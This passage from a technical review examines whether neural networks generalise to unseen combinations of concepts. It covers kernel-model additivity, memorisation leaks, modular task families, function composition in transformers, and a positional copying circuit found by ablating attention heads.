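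A role direction that can be read from a network may also fail to control which concept is bound to which role. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who acted and who was acted upon from the residual streams of three language models. Pushing the models along fitted role directions changed their answers about roles, but changed which person was bound to which role no more than control pushes did.

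Wattenberg and Viégas described one way that a probe could detect a concept well using a direction that has little effect on the model's predictions. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that "toxic" has the direction v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on neutral words that follow toxic ones might find only Av, while the next prediction depends mainly on v. Removing the probe's direction would then barely change the prediction, even though the probe detects toxicity well.

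Transformers can also spread a relation over several positions instead of storing it in one vector. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss work from 2023 in which language models appeared to mark related tokens with matching identifiers, so that "red" and "circle" would belong together if part of their vectors matched. The identifiers could differ between texts, as long as they match within each one. A probe or sparse autoencoder that relies on directions with a fixed meaning could then miss the relation, although comparing the two tokens would reveal it.

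## Unseen combinations: does readable structure let a network generalise?

A network can give the wrong answer for a held-out combination, such as a blue star after training on the other coloured shapes, even when a linear probe can read colour and shape from it. It can also give the right answer when the probe fails.

Suppose the network receives the two-hot code and has to output +1 for a red circle, red square, blue triangle or blue star, and −1 for the other four combinations. We leave the blue star out of training. The red star has the same label as the red triangle, and the blue triangle is +1, so the blue star should be +1. A probe can read the blue star's colour and shape perfectly from its code. But a network that adds a score for "blue" to a score for "star" will probably answer −1, because two of the three blue shapes in training are labelled −1, and so is the only star.

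The opposite case is a network that only has to recognise stars. It can discard colour in its first layer and still classify the held-out blue star correctly, although no probe on later layers could recover the star's colour.

### Models that can only add

Lippl and Stachenfeld work out what a kernel model can do with held-out combinations. A kernel model computes fixed features of its input and learns only how to weight them in a final sum. Here the features come from an infinitely wide network with random weights. The model approximates a trained network whose hidden layers hardly change during training, which happens if the network is very wide or starts from large weights.

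We can write the output for an input x as a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is the inner product of two inputs' features, and training determines the numbers aᵢ. For multi-hot input, K depends only on how many parts two inputs share, even after they pass through the random network. With two factors it has three possible values: κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ for zero, one and two shared parts. No training example shares both parts with the held-out blue star, so

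f(blue star) = κ₀ × (sum of all aᵢ) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum of aᵢ over blue shapes + sum of aᵢ over stars)

This is a constant plus a value for "blue" plus a value for "star". A combination from the training set has an extra term, (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) times its own aᵢ, which lets the model memorise any label and so fit any training set. A new combination lacks this term, so the model can only add up the values of its parts. In the example above, setting κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ to 0, 0.4 and 1 gives an output of −1.1 for the blue star, where the right answer is +1.

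With three or more factors, the model can also use a value for any pair of parts that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this restriction conjunction-wise additivity.

It separates tasks that look much alike. Suppose the model learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and then has to compare A with C. It can solve this by giving each item a rank and subtracting one from the other. Now suppose instead that A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model has to say whether two items are in the same class. If training leaves out the four pairs below, the model's scores for them must satisfy

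f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

Only the pairs on the left are equivalent, so no threshold works. The same is true of "red circle or blue square" in a factored code. By the same reasoning, the model can learn to add the hidden values of two symbols but not to multiply them.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model can also fail when a sum would give the right answer. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, nine symbols have hidden values from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the sum of two of them. It trains only on pairs in which at least one symbol is worth 0, such as (3, 0).

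The model could assign all of this 3 to the symbol, or part of it to the symbol and part to the pair. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually spreads the answer over both. How it divides the answer depends on

S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀)

S is 1/2 for two-hot input and 0 for one-hot composite tokens. If S is 0.4, the symbol gets 2 and the pair gets 1. The new pair (3, 1) has no value of its own, so the model's answer is 2 + 0.67 = 2.67 instead of 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It shrinks every held-out answer by the same factor,

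m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of symbols that training combines with every other symbol, provided their values average zero. With S at 0.4, m rises from 0.67 for one such symbol to 0.89 for four. Random nonlinear layers lower S, and in very deep ReLU networks it approaches 0, which makes the model a lookup table.

The leak can even affect a model that only has to output the colour. Suppose it learns to output +1 for a red circle and a red star and −1 for a blue circle. With the same three values of κ as before, its output for the blue star is −0.47. The sign is right, but the margin is less than half the margin on the training examples.

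Another failure arises when part of the input predicts the answer in training but not afterwards. In a second task, the input is a context and two features. Each feature has six values, three in category 1 and three in category 2. The answer is the category of the first feature in context 1 and of the second feature in context 2. A sum can solve this task because the model can give a value to each pair of a context and a feature.

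The hardest version leaves out all inputs whose first feature is in category 2 and whose second is in category 1. Among the remaining inputs, the answer is category 1 two-thirds of the time in context 1, and category 2 equally often in context 2. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training set right from the context alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the held-out inputs. In context 1, for example, their answer is always category 2. Every kernel model got either all the held-out inputs right or all of them wrong, depending on the depth and nonlinear function of the random network. When training left out fewer combinations, so that the context predicted only 9/16 of the answers, a much wider range of models succeeded.

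Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar failures in image networks. They trained a convolutional network on pairs of handwritten digits, and a residual network and a vision transformer on pairs of small photographs. On new pairs, all three networks' sums were too close to zero, and larger training sets reduced the error. All three also scored below chance on the hardest context task. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively. The convolutional network's features changed substantially during training, and the formula did not predict the exact size of its errors.

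### Features that change during training

The equivalence task becomes solvable if training can change the features. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on this task. The network failed on the held-out pairs when its initial weights were large, as the kernel theory predicts, but answered them correctly when its initial weights were very small.

Their explanation is that small starting weights favour solutions with few distinct hidden units. A unit that gives A, B and C the same weight can serve both (A, B) and (B, C), and it also responds to (A, C). The trained weights showed this pattern. The input contained only separate items, so the network had formed the classes itself.

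Learned features did not remove the other failures. The same kind of network still used the context shortcut in the hardest version of that task. In the addition task, it generalised perfectly when the training symbols were −4 and 4, which put all new values between them, but its answers were still too small when the only training symbol was 0. The kernel theory predicts no difference between values inside and outside the training range.

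### More tasks, larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether ordinary MLPs generalise when the number of possible combinations becomes very large. Their main task generator has M weight matrices, called modules. For each task, it picks up to K modules, multiplies each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. The sum forms the hidden layer of a small ReLU network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. The MLP receives the input numbers and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output as this network. Because the ReLU is applied after the sum, the MLP can't solve the task by computing a separate output for each module and adding them up.

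There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32. The table shows results for an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each, on tasks that use up to three of 16 modules. The middle columns give the R² of a linear decoder for the modules' strengths, and the last column gives the R² of the MLP's answers on held-out tasks.

| Task description | Decoder on the description | Decoder on the third hidden layer | Held-out answers |
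|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The same list, rotated | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Output of an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Strengths with shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Worked examples of the task | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last three rows, a linear decoder reads the modules much better from the hidden layer than from the description, so the network has made them more readable. Held-out accuracy was lower on a second family of tasks, in which the network had to choose actions in a grid world according to a mixture of preferences. It was 92 per cent with the linear descriptions and 82 to 84 per cent with two nonlinear ones.

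Larger networks generalised better, even though they had the capacity to memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that an MLP can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to M, while the number of tasks grows roughly as M to the power K. For large families of tasks, the general solution is therefore much smaller than a table of memorised tasks. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find this solution.

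As the family of tasks grew, the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 on held-out tasks increased more slowly than the total number of tasks, so training had to cover a smaller share of them. The choice of training tasks also mattered. Performance suffered when one module never appeared in training, and when the modules formed two groups that never mixed, like the unconnected red and blue shapes described at the start. Making a few modules very common did no harm, but performance also suffered when some modules appeared in only one training task, perhaps because a network can memorise them.

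Networks that generalised better also had more readable modules. Readability accounted for 94 to 100 per cent of the variance in held-out performance when Redhardt and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and 84 to 93 per cent when they varied the size of the network. They fitted the decoder on training tasks and tested it on held-out ones, which avoids the main pitfall of probing. Even when the description listed the strengths, networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers.

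The correlation does not show that readable parts cause generalisation, since more data or a larger network could improve both independently. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that if a model solves most tasks, and different tasks usually give different answers, some decoder can recover the modules from the task description. This decoder does not use the hidden layers and need not be linear, so the theorem guarantees only that the description contains the necessary information.

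A similar but weaker relation appeared in four text-to-image models. Redhardt and colleagues gave them 27 families of prompts, such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. A vision-language model judged the pictures. The researchers also measured how well a linear classifier could identify the parts of each prompt from a late layer. Across the families, this readability accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variance in success rates.

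### Composing functions step by step

Ramesh and colleagues (2023) generate data in which the parts are functions that a transformer has to apply in sequence. Each input has five function tokens and six data tokens. Most experiments use functions that replace each of the ten possible data tokens with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five steps has its own four functions, plus the option of leaving the data unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains of functions.

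When the transformer wrote out the data after every step, training on 30 to 100 chains was enough for it to carry out all 3,125 almost perfectly. The training set of 21 chains mentioned earlier was not enough. It contains every function, but none of its chains applies one active function after another.

When the transformer had to give the final result directly, it failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. A single pass has to compute the first step in an earlier layer than the second, so a network that can apply two functions in either order may need a copy of each at several depths. When the network writes out every step, it can reuse the same layers for each one.

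Direct answers did work when one function replaced tokens and the other rearranged them. Training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough for the model to handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this case is easier because one function changes only the tokens' identities and the other changes only their positions.

The order of functions in training also limited how well the transformer generalised. If every function can appear at every step, there are 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, possible chains. The transformer did not generalise fully to these from any training set, even with written steps, and its accuracy fell as more functions appeared outside their usual step.

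Attention seems to select the function, and the MLP seems to apply it. In a one-layer transformer, each step attended mainly to the token for the current function and to the data token it had to change. Ramesh and colleagues also applied the final unembedding to the residual stream after each layer of larger transformers. The accuracy of this readout jumped after MLP layers and rarely improved after attention layers.

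### Following a function without representing it

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer that learns what each function does from an example in its input. The input might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and show that "B S D" becomes "pink blue pink". The transformer must then produce the output for "A S B". The example shows that S outputs the third symbol's colour, then the first's, then the third's again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

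The transformer has two encoder layers, which read the input, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. After training on 10,000 such problems, it solved 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones. The new problems could include some functions or colour definitions from training, but not in the same combination.

By switching off attention heads and tracing the effects, Tang and colleagues found a mechanism that works by position:

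1. Each colour in the example's output receives the position of its symbol in the example's input. "Pink blue pink" is thereby linked to the positions third, first, third.
2. Red and blue receive the positions of A and B in the question, which are first and third.
3. For each word of the answer, the decoder takes the next position from the example and copies the colour that has this position in the question.

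To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions of the question's symbols inside the network. The main output head then attended to the other colour, as the mechanism predicts, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, because other heads do the same job in parallel. The team also found a similar circuit in a transformer with more layers, trained on functions with up to five symbols.

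Linear probes could not identify the function above chance anywhere in the residual stream or the attention outputs, so the network handles new combinations of functions and colours without a linearly readable code for the function. It does not need one because the example already shows the pattern and attention only has to copy it. The network does represent position and content separately, much like the roles and fillers of the previous section.

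The mechanism is also narrow. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, as in "S A B", accuracy dropped to chance. They examined only attention heads, because earlier work had found MLP layers less relevant to copying tasks, so the role of this network's MLP layers is unknown. The networks of Ramesh and colleagues often have to output a token that does not occur in the input. Copying cannot produce that token, so these networks have to store each function's table in their weights.

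### MLPs and transformers on the same tasks

Redhardt and colleagues trained both architectures on their tasks with modules. Both generalised with enough data, but the transformer needed fewer distinct training tasks to reach an R² of 0.95. Size is unlikely to explain the difference. The transformer had four layers and a width of 256, which gives about 3 million weights with standard attention matrices, roughly as many as the MLP.

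The kind of computation may matter more. These tasks multiply module strengths by input numbers. Attention multiplies vectors computed from different tokens, while a ReLU MLP has to approximate products. In their proof, Redhardt and colleagues write the product xy as a difference of two squares, ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and approximate each square with many short line segments. They did not test whether this difference between the architectures explains the transformer's advantage, which might not appear in a task without such products.

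Lippl and Stachenfeld compared a vision transformer with a convolutional residual network on the same pairs of photographs. Both showed the memorisation leak and the context shortcut, so attention did not prevent either. Ramesh and colleagues compared their transformers with LSTMs, which failed to generalise to new chains even with written steps.

Less is known about whether the two architectures arrange concepts differently. The filler–role experiments on lists of letters included both, but the experiments on composite tokens described earlier did not compare them. It is therefore still unclear whether an MLP and a transformer trained on the same composite tokens would both give each factor its own subspace.
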